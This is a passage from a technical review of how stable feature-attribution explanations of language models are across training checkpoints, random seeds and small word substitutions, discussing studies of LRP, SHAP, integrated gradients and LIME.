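where $\bar a_{\text{pre}}$ and $\bar a_{\text{post}}$ are the accuracies before and after training. With four options and an accuracy of 70% both times, this is 3% of all questions. The formula doesn't apply to IFEval, which has no answer options, but the two-way count does. If attributions explain corrections, they should move in the opposite direction when the model starts to make a mistake.

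### The scores have to add up

Tan and colleagues point out that the drops in relevance coincided with drops in the logit difference. This is weaker evidence than it would be if the two quantities were independent, because LRP scores should add up to the output, which here is the logit difference. If training changes the difference from +2 to −1, total relevance has to fall by 3, whatever the reason for the change.

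The distribution of that fall among the parts of the input is more informative. Here are two made-up ways in which a model could correct the same mistake:

| | Before | After, mainly through the instruction | After, mainly through other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 0.0 | −2.8 | −0.2 |
| Query | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| Answer so far | 1.2 | 1.1 | −0.5 |
| Total | 2.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

The instruction accounts for 93% of the change in the first version but 7% in the second. Olmo's two largest shifts were closer to the second version, since they came mainly from the query and the answer. Tan and colleagues interpret the earlier shift as greater attention to the meaning of the task and less automatic continuation of the answer. But the model may have just learned a style with fewer commas. A researcher could test this by removing the ban on commas from the prompt. If the preference for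 a comma fell just as much without the ban, the model's habits had changed, and the correction would be weak evidence that it was obeying the instruction.

Their comparison of model sizes has the same weakness. They ran larger models on the cases that Qwen3-0.6B got wrong. They found negative relevance in all three parts for the cases that the larger models corrected, but almost unchanged relevance for the others. A corrected case has a negative logit difference by definition, so its total relevance should be negative too.

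The sum is only approximate, as Tan and colleagues note that AttnLRP does not enforce an exact total. They also leave out special tokens, such as the beginning-of-text marker, which often receive a lot of relevance. They divide the remaining scores by the largest absolute value. Reporting the raw scores, including those of the special tokens, would show how much of each logit difference the three parts account for.

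Even then, how LRP divides a total can depend on details of the computation. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of multiplying 2, 3 and 4. AttnLRP splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors. If a network computes (2 × 3) × 4, the inputs receive 6, 6 and 12, but if it computes 2 × (3 × 4), they receive 12, 6 and 6. The output and the total relevance are 24 in both cases. Checkpoints of one model share an architecture, so this exact problem doesn't arise between them, but fine-tuning could still rearrange the internal computation and move relevance between tokens without changing the model's behaviour.

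Masking tokens can check attributions without relying on LRP's rules. Tan and colleagues masked the highest-scoring tokens in each of 60 failures until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP and 3.7 with a gradient method, so the AttnLRP scores did identify influential tokens. Masking the instruction at every Olmo checkpoint would show directly whether it gained influence during training.

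### How many failures could they explain?

The method requires a failure that begins at an identifiable token and has a suitable alternative at that point. Four language models proposed the first wrong token, and human annotators checked the majority's choice. The annotators then looked for a better token among the model's ten most likely ones, and after that among those of a larger model from the same family. If neither list had one, they tried to supply a token themselves. Most failures did not pass all the steps. Adding up the published exclusion rates for the main analysis, which used Qwen3 models, gives these shares:

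| Benchmark | Type of task | Failures left for analysis |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 13.5% |
| GAIA2 | Acting as an agent with tools | 15% |
| EvalPlus | Programming | 20% |
| MATH | Mathematics | 36% |

On IFEval, 67.3% of the failures were excluded because there was no suitable alternative token. The remaining cases are probably simpler than average, since changing a single token could correct the answer. If the Olmo experiment used the same filter, its results also apply to only a minority of failures.

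Attribution did not explain all the remaining cases either. Of 57 failures on IFEval, EvalPlus and MATH, 34 had a visible cause in the scores of the input tokens. For the other 23, Tan and colleagues built graphs of how relevance moved between layers, which explained some of them. Mathematics failures were the hardest to explain. In the first round of annotation, they identified a failure pattern in only 5 of 16 mathematics cases, compared with 18 of 21 on IFEval. In one case, Qwen3-0.6B was calculating 1.0175 to the power of 20 and had correctly written 1.4, but then predicted 0 instead of 1 as the next digit. The input scores could not show where the multiplication had gone wrong. Deciding what counts as a visible cause also takes some judgement, and the two annotators initially agreed on 71% of the IFEval cases and 50% of the mathematics cases.

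### Evidence from other checkpoint studies

No comparable study seems to have followed input attributions through the pretraining or post-training of a large generative model, so Tan and colleagues' findings rest on one model and one training run. Research on related questions usually examines the inside of the network. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses integrated gradients to estimate how much internal features contribute to a model's output as pretraining proceeds. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) asks which parameter changes between two checkpoints caused a change in behaviour. It mixes the two sets of parameters,

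$$\theta^* = \theta_b + \alpha \odot (\theta_s - \theta_b)$$

where each entry of $\alpha$ determines how much of one parameter's change to include. This could identify the parameters responsible for Olmo's corrections, but not the words in the prompt that they made more influential.

*Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (2023) offers some support for the idea that post-training makes models more responsive to instructions. It measured how much a model's attention changed when an instruction preceded a sentence. In the deeper layers, the effect faded in the base model LLaMA but grew in Alpaca and Vicuna, two versions of it fine-tuned to follow instructions. Random text in place of the instruction did not have this effect. The sentences were not selected because a model had failed on them, and attention weights don't have to add up to a logit difference, so neither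 of these can explain the result. But attention shows where a model takes information from, not how much a word contributes to the output.

A second training run would show how much attributions vary by chance. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) compares internal activations in this way, and also compares post-trained models with their own base models. The concentration of activity in a few components came mostly from the base model, so high concentration after reinforcement learning was not evidence that the reinforcement learning had caused it. For Olmo, a similar comparison would mean repeating SFT with a new seed and explaining the same token pairs in both runs.

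## Do equally accurate training runs give the same explanation?

Repeating the post-training of a seven-billion-parameter model is expensive, but fine-tuning a small classifier takes minutes, and researchers have done it hundreds of times with different seeds. Two equally accurate classifiers usually share some but not all of their most important words, and the overlap ranges from nearly complete to almost none. It seems to depend on how much of the model the researchers retrained and on whether the label depends on one word or many.

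### Two trained models and one with a random head

In 2021, Zafar and colleagues compared pairs of training runs for four language models: BERT, RoBERTa, and their smaller versions DistilBERT and DistilRoBERTa. Three of the four tasks were to classify sentiment, in financial headlines, single sentences from film reviews (SST-2) and whole film reviews (IMDB). The fourth was to identify a person's profession from a short biography. For each of the 16 combinations of model and task, the two classifiers predicted the same class for 88% to 98% of the texts. Zafar and colleagues compared explanations only for these texts.

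The study used Kernel SHAP and three gradient-based explainers: integrated gradients, vanilla gradients and SmoothGrad. Vanilla gradients scores each token by the length of its gradient vector, and SmoothGrad averages the gradients from several noisy copies of the input. For reference, the study also compared each trained model with a copy that had a random classification head. The table gives the average Jaccard@25%, which measures the overlap between the top quarters of tokens, and the number of combinations in which the two kinds of comparison differed by no more than 0.10.

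| Explainer | Two trained models | Trained model and random head | Within 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradients | 0.68 | 0.69 | 14 of 16 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.67 | 0.64 | 12 of 16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.50 | 7 of 16 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0 of 16 |

For the three gradient methods, a second training run changed the explanation about as much as replacing the trained head with a random one did. One headline reported that Nokia shares had fallen by 50% in a year. The trained classifier and the one with a random head both classified it as negative, and vanilla gradients selected the same eight tokens for both. These included "down", but also "friday", "euros", a comma and a full stop.

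It would be easy to conclude that two trained models are as different as a trained and an untrained one. But the "untrained" model was not untrained in the usual sense. It kept the pretrained encoder, and only the small layers on top were random. A short derivation, which is not in the paper, shows why this matters so much for vanilla gradients. These classifiers average the encoder's outputs into one vector $h$, and the head computes the score $s$ from $h$. By the chain rule, the gradient for token $t$ is

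$$\nabla_{x_t} s = J_t^{\top} g, \qquad J_t = \frac{\partial h}{\partial x_t}, \qquad g = \nabla_h s$$

The matrix $J_t$ depends only on the encoder, while the head affects only $g$, which is the same for every token. If $g$ points in a random direction in $d$ dimensions, the expected squared length of the gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|J_t^{\top} g\big\|^2 = \frac{\|g\|^2}{d}\,\|J_t\|_F^2$$

where $\|J_t\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $J_t$. The tokens with the longest gradients therefore tend to be those to which the encoder is most sensitive, whatever the head does with its output. Zafar and colleagues used lengths because the alternative, the dot product of gradient and embedding, did worse in nearly all their tests of which tokens the prediction depended on.

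Unlike these lengths, Kernel SHAP scores keep their sign, and a new head can turn a supporting word into an opposing one. This probably explains why the average overlap for Kernel SHAP fell to 0.29. Without one odd case, RoBERTa on IMDB, the average is 0.25. In that case the overlap with the random head was 0.85, and the head seems to have put almost every review in the same class.

The comparison also favours the random head. Zafar and colleagues fine-tuned either none of the encoder or its last two layers, whichever worked better. Where they fine-tuned two layers, the second trained model had its own version of those layers, while the model with the random head kept the first model's version and so had more parameters in common with the first model. On the biographies, a random head was right only 1% to 3% of the time, so the model with the random head can have agreed with the first model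 on only a few dozen of the 1,000 texts explained.

Zafar and colleagues also removed tokens in order of importance until the prediction changed. For BERT on SST-2 with a random head, this took 26% of the tokens when SHAP chose the order and 49% when the order was random. They count SHAP's advantage as a failure, because they expected explanations of an untrained model to be no better than random. The result is less damaging than it looks, because a random head still assigns classes by a fixed calculation, and a good explainer should find the tokens that affect it.

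The SHAP overlap of 0.65 between trained models may be too high. The overlap was 0.68 for BERT on IMDB, but when the same group later ran SHAP repeatedly on a single BERT model, it was 0.38 or less for at least half of the reviews. Explanations of two different models should not overlap more than repeated explanations of the same model. The researchers may have given both models the same random subsets of words, which would have raised the overlap by giving both explanations similar sampling errors.

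Integrated gradients has no such noise, and its agreement varied widely between encoders. The published figures, averaged over the four tasks, are 0.74 for DistilBERT, 0.59 for DistilRoBERTa, 0.53 for BERT and 0.40 for RoBERTa. The distilled models have half as many layers as the other two, so depth may affect agreement, but four encoders are too few to tell.

### Two hundred versions of one classifier

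Seeing how explanations are distributed takes more than two runs per case. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024), translated from a 2023 French paper, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues fine-tuned the French model CamemBERT with 200 seeds to tell news reports from opinion pieces. They used 10,000 articles from the Belgian broadcaster RTBF.

The accuracies ranged from 93.1% to 96.6%, which is too wide a range to call all the models equally good. To select equivalent models, Bogaert and colleagues compared the highest accuracy $a$ and the lowest accuracy $b$ in a group:

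$$z = \frac{|a-b|}{\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}}, \qquad p = \frac{a+b}{2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of test articles, and a value above 1.96 counts as a significant difference. The 100 models with the closest accuracies lay between 95.0% and 95.7%, which gives a $z$ of 1.05 for 1,000 articles, so they passed. The 150 closest lay between 94.5% and 95.9% and failed, with a $z$ of 2.07. The usual test for two independent samples has $2/n$ in place of $1/n$, which would lower the 2.07 to 1.46, so the selection was stricter than necessary. Passing doesn't prove that the models are equally accurate, because with 1,000 articles the test cannot detect differences below about 1.3 percentage points.

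They then explained two news texts of about 50 tokens each with LRP. For each text, they repeatedly divided the models into two halves, joined the explanations of each half into one list, and calculated the Pearson correlation between the two lists. This estimates the correlation between the explanations of two individual models. With all 200 models, the correlation was 0.15 for one text and 0.39 for the other. With only the 100 most accurate models, it was 0.15 and 0.42, and no selection of models raised it above 0.19 for the first text or 0.47 for the second. Differences in accuracy therefore did not cause the explanations to differ.

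The low averages did not come from a few outliers either. The models trained with seeds 1, 2 and 3 all correctly classified a text about a parliamentary motion calling for negotiations as news. The explanations for seeds 1 and 2 highlighted mainly punctuation, quotation marks and conjunctions, while the explanation for seed 3 highlighted the French words for "parties", "government" and "European Union". A reader might conclude from the first explanation alone that the classifier relies on the style of news reports, or from the third alone that it relies on mentions of political actors.

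Two texts are limited evidence for general claims, and the gap between their results shows how much the result depends on the text. In his 2025 thesis, Bogaert examined eight more texts from the same task. He measured the correlation between one model's explanation and the mean explanation of the others, which is roughly the square root of the correlation between two models' explanations. It was about 0.5 for four long texts and 0.7 for four short ones, equivalent to about 0.25 and 0.5 between two models. The original two texts would score about 0.4 and 0.6 on Bogaert's measure.

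### How much of the model was retrained?

An experiment in the same thesis helps to explain why studies disagree. Bogaert trained another set of CamemBERT classifiers with the encoder frozen, so that only the head learned the task. Their average accuracy was 96.0%, the same as with full fine-tuning, but their explanations were more similar to one another for all eight texts. The models with frozen encoders also relied on different words. In one short report, they gave more relevance to "policiers" (police officers) and "chargé" (charged), while the fully fine-tuned models gave more to "selon les journalistes" (according to the journalists) at the end.

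All the frozen models contain the same encoder, which came from a single pretraining run with its own random choices. Bogaert points out that freezing hides this source of variation more than it removes it. Stable explanations alone are therefore not a good enough reason to recommend freezing.

He also tested whether the amount of information that fine-tuning can store explains the difference. He reduced many of the parameters to four bits each after training, which cut that amount almost 50-fold for the fully fine-tuned models. Their explanations became hardly more similar, so the number of adjustable bits is a poor predictor of stability.

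Simpler models can avoid the problem. Bogaert and colleagues compared CamemBERT with a logistic regression that used 19 linguistic features, such as the proportions of adjectives, numbers, negations, first-person pronouns and quotation marks. Only one set of coefficients best fits the training data in a logistic regression, so every run produced the same coefficients and explanations. The logistic regression was 88.9% accurate. To score individual words, the researchers divided each feature's coefficient among the words that contributed to it. For the text about the motion, the quotation marks and verbs scored highest.

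They then looked for patterns among the words that ten CamemBERT models consistently rated as important, and turned these patterns into nine more features, including verbs of quotation ("affirmed") and discourse markers ("in short"). The new features raised accuracy on RTBF articles to 89.6%, which was not a significant gain. On articles from another publisher, *Le Soir*, accuracy rose from 76.8% to 80.6%, compared with 90.5% for the best CamemBERT model. So the explanations, though unstable, contained useful information when combined across several models.

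The regression's explanations also have limits. Two of its original features, average word length and variety of vocabulary, describe the whole text, so they cannot appear in the scores of individual words. Its coefficients would also change with a different sample of training articles, though not with a different seed.

### When one word decides the label

Real articles differ in too many ways to show what makes explanations vary, so Loncour and colleagues (March 2026) built a task with a known answer. Each of its 10,000 ten-word sentences contained a first name, "John" in one class and "James" in the other. Everything else was the same in both classes. All 100 RoBERTa models they analysed reached 100% accuracy, and LRP gave nearly all the relevance to the name. Across 80 sentences, the correlation between the models' explanations and the mean explanation was close to 1.

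This result helps check the method. If LRP itself made explanations erratic, it would have done so here too, so the low correlations for news articles probably come more from the classifiers or the task than from LRP. The result does not prove that LRP is accurate for harder tasks.

Shuffling the words of every sentence in both training and testing lowered the correlation slightly, even though word order is irrelevant to the task. The drop was significant in all but one of the comparisons. In the thesis, Bogaert found the same after adding a full stop to every sentence, which also raised the relevance of the final word. So even when one word determines the answer, the small scores of other words change from seed to seed.

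Another version kept "John" in one class and replaced "James" with a random word in the other. The models could still classify every sentence correctly, but the evidence for the second class was now that a name was missing. The explanations' correlation with the mean explanation dropped to about 0.7, and the correlation between two models' explanations dropped to about 0.5. LRP can assign relevance only to words that are present, so its scores could not show that the missing name was the reason.

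*Explainability and machine learning (for text)* (Loncour, 2025), a master's thesis with an earlier version of these experiments, offers an explanation for why the models agreed even this well. The replacement word rarely fitted the sentence, and on average it received the highest score, so the models had apparently learned to detect that something was out of place. When Loncour deleted the name instead of replacing it, in texts of 50 words, the correlation averaged about 0.6 and fell as low as 0.45.

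Correlation can also make such agreement look more meaningful than it is. If both models give slightly higher scores to the first and last words, the correlation can be high even when all the scores are small. In the missing-name class, Loncour and colleagues found higher average relevance at the beginning and end of sentences. Two models can both show this pattern even if the reasons for their predictions differ.

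The real tasks roughly fit the pattern. Explanations were more stable for a classifier that sorted arXiv abstracts into astrophysics and number theory than for one that separated news from opinion. Loncour and colleagues suggest that the two sciences have more distinctive vocabularies, which is consistent with the models' accuracies of 99.8% on the abstracts and about 96% on the articles. But the abstracts were also shorter than the articles (148 tokens compared with 339) and in English instead of French, which meant using a different pretrained model.

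Text length has some effect on stability. In Loncour's version of the John and James task, explanations were less stable for sentences of 50 words than for sentences of ten, because the longer sentences had more irrelevant words with small, variable scores. The name still ranked first every time in the short sentences and in the long text he examined more closely. The correlations for the long texts stayed well above 0.9, so length can't by itself account for values near 0.5 in real articles.

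### When many words could decide it

Distinctive vocabulary is not enough to make explanations stable. Loncour compared the explanations of 100 equivalent CamemBERT models on 50-word French film reviews from the website AlloCiné, which are full of words such as "superb" and "boring". The correlation with the mean explanation was only about 0.5 for both positive and negative reviews, no better than for many texts in which the name was missing. Explanations were also less stable for opinion pieces than for news reports, although he had expected the expressive language of opinion pieces to make them more stable.

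His suggestion is that these texts contain too many strong words. If any of several words is enough to identify the class, different models can rely on different ones. A made-up case shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that a text of $n$ words contains $k$ equally good clues, and that each model gives a score of 1 to one clue, chosen at random, and 0 to everything else. With many models, the correlation between one explanation and the mean is

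$$\sqrt{\frac{1/k - 1/n}{1 - 1/n}}$$

For a text of 50 words, this is 1 with one clue, 0.70 with two, 0.48 with four and 0.33 with eight. These values would be the same even if every classifier were perfectly accurate and the explainer described each one perfectly. Real classifiers combine clues instead of choosing one, which would make their explanations more similar than in this example.

The experiments therefore support the claim that explanations agree when the label depends on one word or a few, and can disagree when the text offers many interchangeable clues, even if each clue is obvious to a human reader. Easier tasks do not always have more stable explanations. The AlloCiné models were less accurate than those for a shortened version of the news task (87.5% compared with 90.9%), but their explanations were about equally stable overall. The missing-name task was perfectly learnable,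 but its explanations were unstable.

The arXiv result fits this explanation less well, because an abstract about galaxies presumably contains many astronomical terms. Nobody has counted the clues in these datasets, so the explanation is still a hypothesis. A simple test would be to put one, two, four or eight interchangeable names in otherwise identical sentences and check whether the correlation falls as the number of names increases.

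Bogaert asked annotators to highlight the words that showed whether a text was news or opinion. The annotators agreed slightly more on opinion pieces than on news, while the classifiers agreed less. With only ten texts, this is at most a hint that a person's sense of which texts have clear clues is a poor guide to which explanations will stay the same when the seed changes.

### Why did five DistilBERT models agree so well?

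*The Attribution Impossibility* (May 2026) tested DistilBERT and found only 14.5% of neighbouring token pairs unstable, which seems to contradict the CamemBERT experiments. The average Spearman correlation between its five models was 0.956 after one epoch and 0.965 after three. A pair counted as unstable if its order differed between models more than 10% of the time, so one model out of five with a different order was enough. The unstable pairs included "not" and "bad".

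The contrast with correlations of 0.15 and 0.39 is striking, but the studies measured different things:

| Study | Model | Explainer | Texts | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zafar and colleagues | Four encoders, at most two layers fine-tuned | Gradients, SHAP | Headlines, reviews, biographies | Jaccard@25% of 0.56 to 0.68 |
| Bogaert and colleagues | CamemBERT | LRP | Two news texts of about 50 tokens | Pearson 0.15 and 0.39 |
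| Loncour and colleagues | RoBERTa | LRP | Ten-word sentences with "John" or "James" | Close to 1 with the mean |
| Loncour | CamemBERT | LRP | Film reviews of 50 words | About 0.5 with the mean |
| *The Attribution Impossibility* | DistilBERT | Attention received | Ten short sentences | Spearman 0.956 |

The explainer is probably the most important difference. The DistilBERT test did not use SHAP or LRP. It scored each token by the attention it receives from the other tokens, averaged over all layers and attention heads:

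$$a_j = \frac{1}{LHn}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{n} A^{(l,h)}_{i,j}$$

$A^{(l,h)}_{i,j}$ is the attention from token $i$ to token $j$ in head $h$ of layer $l$. This formula doesn't include the classifier's output, so the scores are the same for the positive and negative classes, and they can be computed before the model has learned anything about sentiment. All five models started with the same pretrained attention patterns, so their scores would have agreed perfectly without any fine-tuning.

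The missing control is a comparison between the fine-tuned models and the original DistilBERT. If the correlation between them were also about 0.95, the agreement would come mostly from pretraining, much as the gradient agreement in the random-head test came largely from the encoder.

The models also had little training in which to diverge. With 2,000 examples and a batch size of 16, they received 125 updates in one epoch and 375 in three. The CamemBERT models received 4,000 updates at the same learning rate, from two passes through 8,000 articles in batches of four. The proportion of unstable pairs did not change between one and three epochs, but with so few updates this is weak evidence about what longer training would do.

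Sentence length and sample size matter too. In the accompanying test with random noise, the ten sentences had 59 neighbouring pairs, or about seven tokens per sentence. Swapping two tokens with adjacent ranks in a list of seven lowers the Spearman correlation from 1 to 0.964, so a correlation of 0.956 is equivalent to slightly more than one such swap. If the number of pairs was similar after fine-tuning, 14.5% is eight or nine pairs. Even if the pairs were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 8% to 26%.

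*The Attribution Impossibility* calls these results preliminary and warns that attention weights are not SHAP values. The results are compatible with the CamemBERT findings, because fine-tuning could leave a model's average attention almost unchanged while different seeds produce classifiers that use the attended words differently. Showing this directly would require computing LRP and attention scores for the same models and texts.

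### Are sentence scores steadier than word scores?

If explanations differ because models rely on different words that serve the same purpose, scoring larger units might help. Two classifiers that rely on different words in the same sentence would then both score that sentence highly. In *More Than Words* (2021), Zafar and colleagues tested this with the same four encoders on IMDB reviews, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles. They computed SHAP scores by removing whole sentences, then compared the top quarter of sentences between two training runs, as they had done for tokens.

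The table shows the median Jaccard@25% for sentences minus that for tokens, in percentage points:

| Texts | Average number of sentences | BERT | RoBERTa | DistilBERT | DistilRoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 10 | +20 | +5 | +14 | +22 |
| Medical abstracts | 8 | +15 | +11 | +9 | +17 |
| Wikipedia articles | 117 | −25 | −19 | −25 | −4 |

The selected sentences were steadier for the shorter texts than for the long articles. With BERT on IMDB, the two runs selected exactly the same sentences for 53% of the reviews. That is far more than chance, since two random pairs of sentences from an eight-sentence review would match only about 4% of the time.

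Lower sampling noise in SHAP can explain only part of this improvement. Integrated gradients involves no sampling, but when Zafar and colleagues added up its scores within each sentence, the sentence scores were still more stable than the word scores in seven of the eight cases with shorter texts. Adding the scores cancels some of the differences between individual words.

The results of the comparison with a random head depended on the attribution method. With SHAP, sentence explanations of the trained model and the random-head model overlapped less than token explanations in 10 of 12 cases, which is the desired result. For BERT on IMDB, the two models' explanations had no top sentence in common for 49% of the reviews and no top token in common for 8%. This difference is partly due to the number of units, because two pairs of sentences drawn at random from eight have no sentence in common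 54% of the time, while long lists of tokens almost always share something by chance. With integrated gradients, sentence explanations overlapped more than token explanations in 10 of 12 cases.

Sentence scores are also less precise than token scores, though more stable. For BERT on IMDB, removing the highest-scoring tokens changed the prediction after an average of 15% of the text had been removed, compared with 61% when removing the highest-scoring sentences.

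## Do explanations survive small changes to the input or the training data?

Tests of input stability keep the model fixed and replace a few words of the text. In 2021 and 2022 experiments with small classifiers, replacing a single word often changed how the words ranked in an explanation, even though the predicted class stayed the same. But many of the replacements also changed the meaning of the text or the classifier's confidence, in which case a different explanation may be correct. There is much less evidence about changes to the training data. The main study identified training settings that make explanations more stable, but it used tables of numbers rather than text.

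### Why text needs word substitutions

A researcher can test an image classifier by adding a tiny number to every pixel, which gives an image that looks the same to people. Text can't be changed this way, because adding a little noise to the embedding of "film" gives a vector that doesn't correspond to any word. The smallest edits to a text are replacing, adding or removing a word or a letter.

Most tests replace words one for one, so that each score for the original text can be compared with the score at the same position in the changed text. Insertions and deletions break this match, and a paraphrase changes too much at once. Even a replacement can break it, because the new word may consist of several tokens. Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021) solved this in *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* by giving the whole word the token score with the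 largest absolute value.

Researchers often choose the replacements using word vectors, which place words with similar uses close together. Antonyms also have similar uses, so researchers prefer vectors adjusted to keep antonyms apart. Many leave very common words such as "the" unchanged and require the new word to be the same part of speech. None of these steps guarantees that the sentence keeps its meaning.

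### Searching for the worst synonyms

Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, define stability as the result of a search. They look for the edited text $\tilde x$ whose ranking of words differs most from that of the original text $x$:

$$\min_{\tilde x}\ \rho\big(m(x),\, m(\tilde x)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |s(x)-s(\tilde x)| \le \tau \ \text{ and at most } k \text{ replaced words}$$

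Here $m$ is the ranking, $\rho$ is Spearman's correlation, and $s$ is the probability of the class that the model predicted for the original text. They set $k$ to 4 and $\tau$ to 0.1 for BERT. The limit on $s$ is meant to ensure the model treats the two texts as similar, which is why they regard stability as one aspect of faithfulness.

Trying every combination is not feasible. A text of 20 words with eight synonyms each has about 20 million versions with exactly four replacements. The search therefore starts with the most important word, picks the synonym that changes the ranking most, and moves on to the next word until it reaches one of the limits. These are the average correlations for BERT, from 200 texts per dataset and three training runs:

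| Explainer | SST-2 (19 words on average) | AG News (36 words) | Yelp (120 words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradients | 0.850 | 0.843 | 0.798 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.729 | 0.761 | 0.793 |
| Occlusion | 0.604 | 0.609 | 0.662 |
| LIME | 0.458 | 0.115 | 0.002 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.351 | 0.457 | 0.569 |
| Gradient×input | 0.336 | 0.390 | 0.559 |
| Random scores | −0.343 | −0.392 | −0.254 |

Occlusion blanks out one token at a time and records the drop in the output. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a blank input.

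Two random rankings have an average correlation of zero, but the random explainer scores below zero because it produces a new ranking for every synonym the search tries, and the search keeps the one that differs most from the original. A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, shows the size of this effect for a text of 20 words. Correlations between random rankings of that length have a standard deviation of 0.23, so the lowest of ten averages about −0.35, close to the figure for SST-2, and the lowest of 100 averages about −0.57. The chance level in a worst-case test therefore depends on how many edits the search tries, and scores from studies with different searches are not directly comparable.

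The search may also explain LIME's poor results, which get worse as the texts get longer. Yin and colleagues used between 100 and 800 samples per explanation, while LIME's default is 5,000. If LIME drew new samples for each edited text, the search would have favoured edits whose samples happened to lower the correlation, as well as edits with influential synonyms. The results should therefore be compared with the lowest correlation from many runs on the unchanged text, because the average would understate this effect.

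Vanilla gradients and gradient×input use the same gradient, but their scores are far apart. One reason may be that vanilla gradients use the gradient's length, which is computed from a sum of squares. Gradient×input adds up hundreds of positive and negative products, which can nearly cancel, so a small change in the gradient can move a token far up or down the ranking. Yin and colleagues suspect that such cancellation explains the poor performance of gradient×input in another of their tests, where they removed the top-scoring tokens. The same contrast appears between two versions of an explainer they propose, which takes several small steps towards a lower output instead of using one gradient. On SST-2, the version based on length scored 0.853 and the one based on a product scored 0.605.

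The high score of vanilla gradients counts only partly in their favor, because in Zafar and colleagues' test a random classification head changed these explanations no more than a second training run did. Scores also depend on the model as well as the explainer. For a BiLSTM, an older type of network that reads the text in both directions, gradient×input scored between 0.69 and 0.81, although the limit on the change in probability was looser (0.2). Yin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from a low score whether the model or the explainer is responsible.

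### How much does one word matter?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Can We Really Trust Explanations?*, presented in October 2022, varied the number of replaced words. They tested BERT and a BiLSTM on 500 correctly classified texts of 10 to 100 words from each of two collections of film reviews. Their replacements share all their basic units of meaning with the original word, according to a dictionary of such units. For example, "writer" is made up of "human", "compile" and "literature", so "poet" can replace it. Their search required the same predicted class but set no limit on the change in probability. For BERT, the average Spearman correlations were:

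| Explainer | SST-2, one word | SST-2, three words | IMDB, one word | IMDB, three words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Gradient×input | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

Leave-one-out is almost the same as occlusion. The paper's "vanilla gradient" is gradient×input, so its low score agrees with the result of Yin and colleagues.

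Replacing one word caused most of the drop in correlation, and replacing two more lowered the correlations on SST-2 by only another 0.03 to 0.06. Part of the first drop is unavoidable, because the new word can have a different score from the old one. Suppose that the top word in a 20-word text falls to the bottom when it is replaced, while the other 19 keep their order. All 20 ranks change, and the correlation is 0.71, the same as the average for integrated gradients on SST-2. Such falls were not necessarily typical, but a correlation of 0.71 is possible without any reordering of the unchanged words. Ranking only the unchanged words would show whether the edit affected the rest of the explanation.

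The paper's measure of how many words change rank also overstates the instability, because moving one word from the top of the ranking to the bottom is enough to change every rank. After one replacement, between 80% and 93% of the words in SST-2 texts had a different rank, depending on the explainer. The overlap of the five most important words is easier to interpret, and it ranged from 2.8 words for gradient×input to 3.9 for LIME.

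LIME was the most stable explainer in this study but one of the least stable in the other. The number of samples or the random seed could explain the difference. If LIME uses the same seed for two texts of equal length, it deletes the same positions from both, and the two explanations share many of their sampling errors. Neither paper reports how similar two LIME explanations of an unchanged text were, so LIME's place in either ranking is uncertain. Results for integrated gradients were more consistent, with a correlation on SST-2 of 0.71 after one replacement in this study and 0.73 after up to four in the other study's search.

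### Deliberate and random replacements

A worst-case search shows what someone could achieve by trying to manipulate an explanation. It says less about what happens when two people describe the same film in slightly different words. Sinha and colleagues provide a comparison by also choosing replacements at random from those that passed their filters. The table gives the average Spearman correlation for integrated gradients on SST-2, with negative values counted as zero:

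| Share of words replaced | DistilBERT, worst found | DistilBERT, random | RoBERTa, worst found | RoBERTa, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 20–30% | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 40–50% | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

With few replacements, random choices lowered DistilBERT's score from 1 by more than half as much as a deliberate attack did. Ordinary rewording therefore also changes the ranking, but less than an attack does.

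DistilBERT's average confidence in its prediction fell from 0.97 to 0.82 after four replacements, while RoBERTa's stayed at 0.98. In one example, "a sometimes tedious film" became "a occasionally exasperating flick", and DistilBERT's confidence that the review was negative dropped from 0.98 to 0.57. An explanation should change when the model becomes almost undecided, so RoBERTa's results are better evidence of instability. However, a probability near 1 can stay almost constant even when the underlying score changes. If the score of a two-class model rises from 4 to 6, for instance, the probability only rises from 0.98 to just under 1.

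Sinha and colleagues also tested a BERT model that they had trained on deliberately misleading examples to make its predictions more robust. Its correlation was 0.53 with up to 10% of the words replaced, lower than for either of the other models, so robust predictions evidently don't guarantee stable explanations. But without an ordinary BERT model for comparison, we can't tell whether this training made the explanations more or less stable.

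In *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022) attacked integrated gradients, gradient-based saliency maps and attention weights on five datasets, using six types of network for most of the datasets. They found no type of network that was significantly more robust than the others for integrated gradients or saliency maps. Attention weights were more stable in transformers than in the older networks, and within BERT they were more stable in the early layers than in the later ones.

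Their edits also worked, though less well, on models and explainers they weren't designed for. The researchers also built a fixed list of common replacements that needs no access to the classifier. If the same edit affects several models and explainers, its effect probably doesn't depend on a quirk of one of them. But some replacements on the list are odd, such as "cinematographic" for "movie", "tar" for "oil" and "whopping" for "great". A classifier may process a sentence differently simply because it contains such a word.

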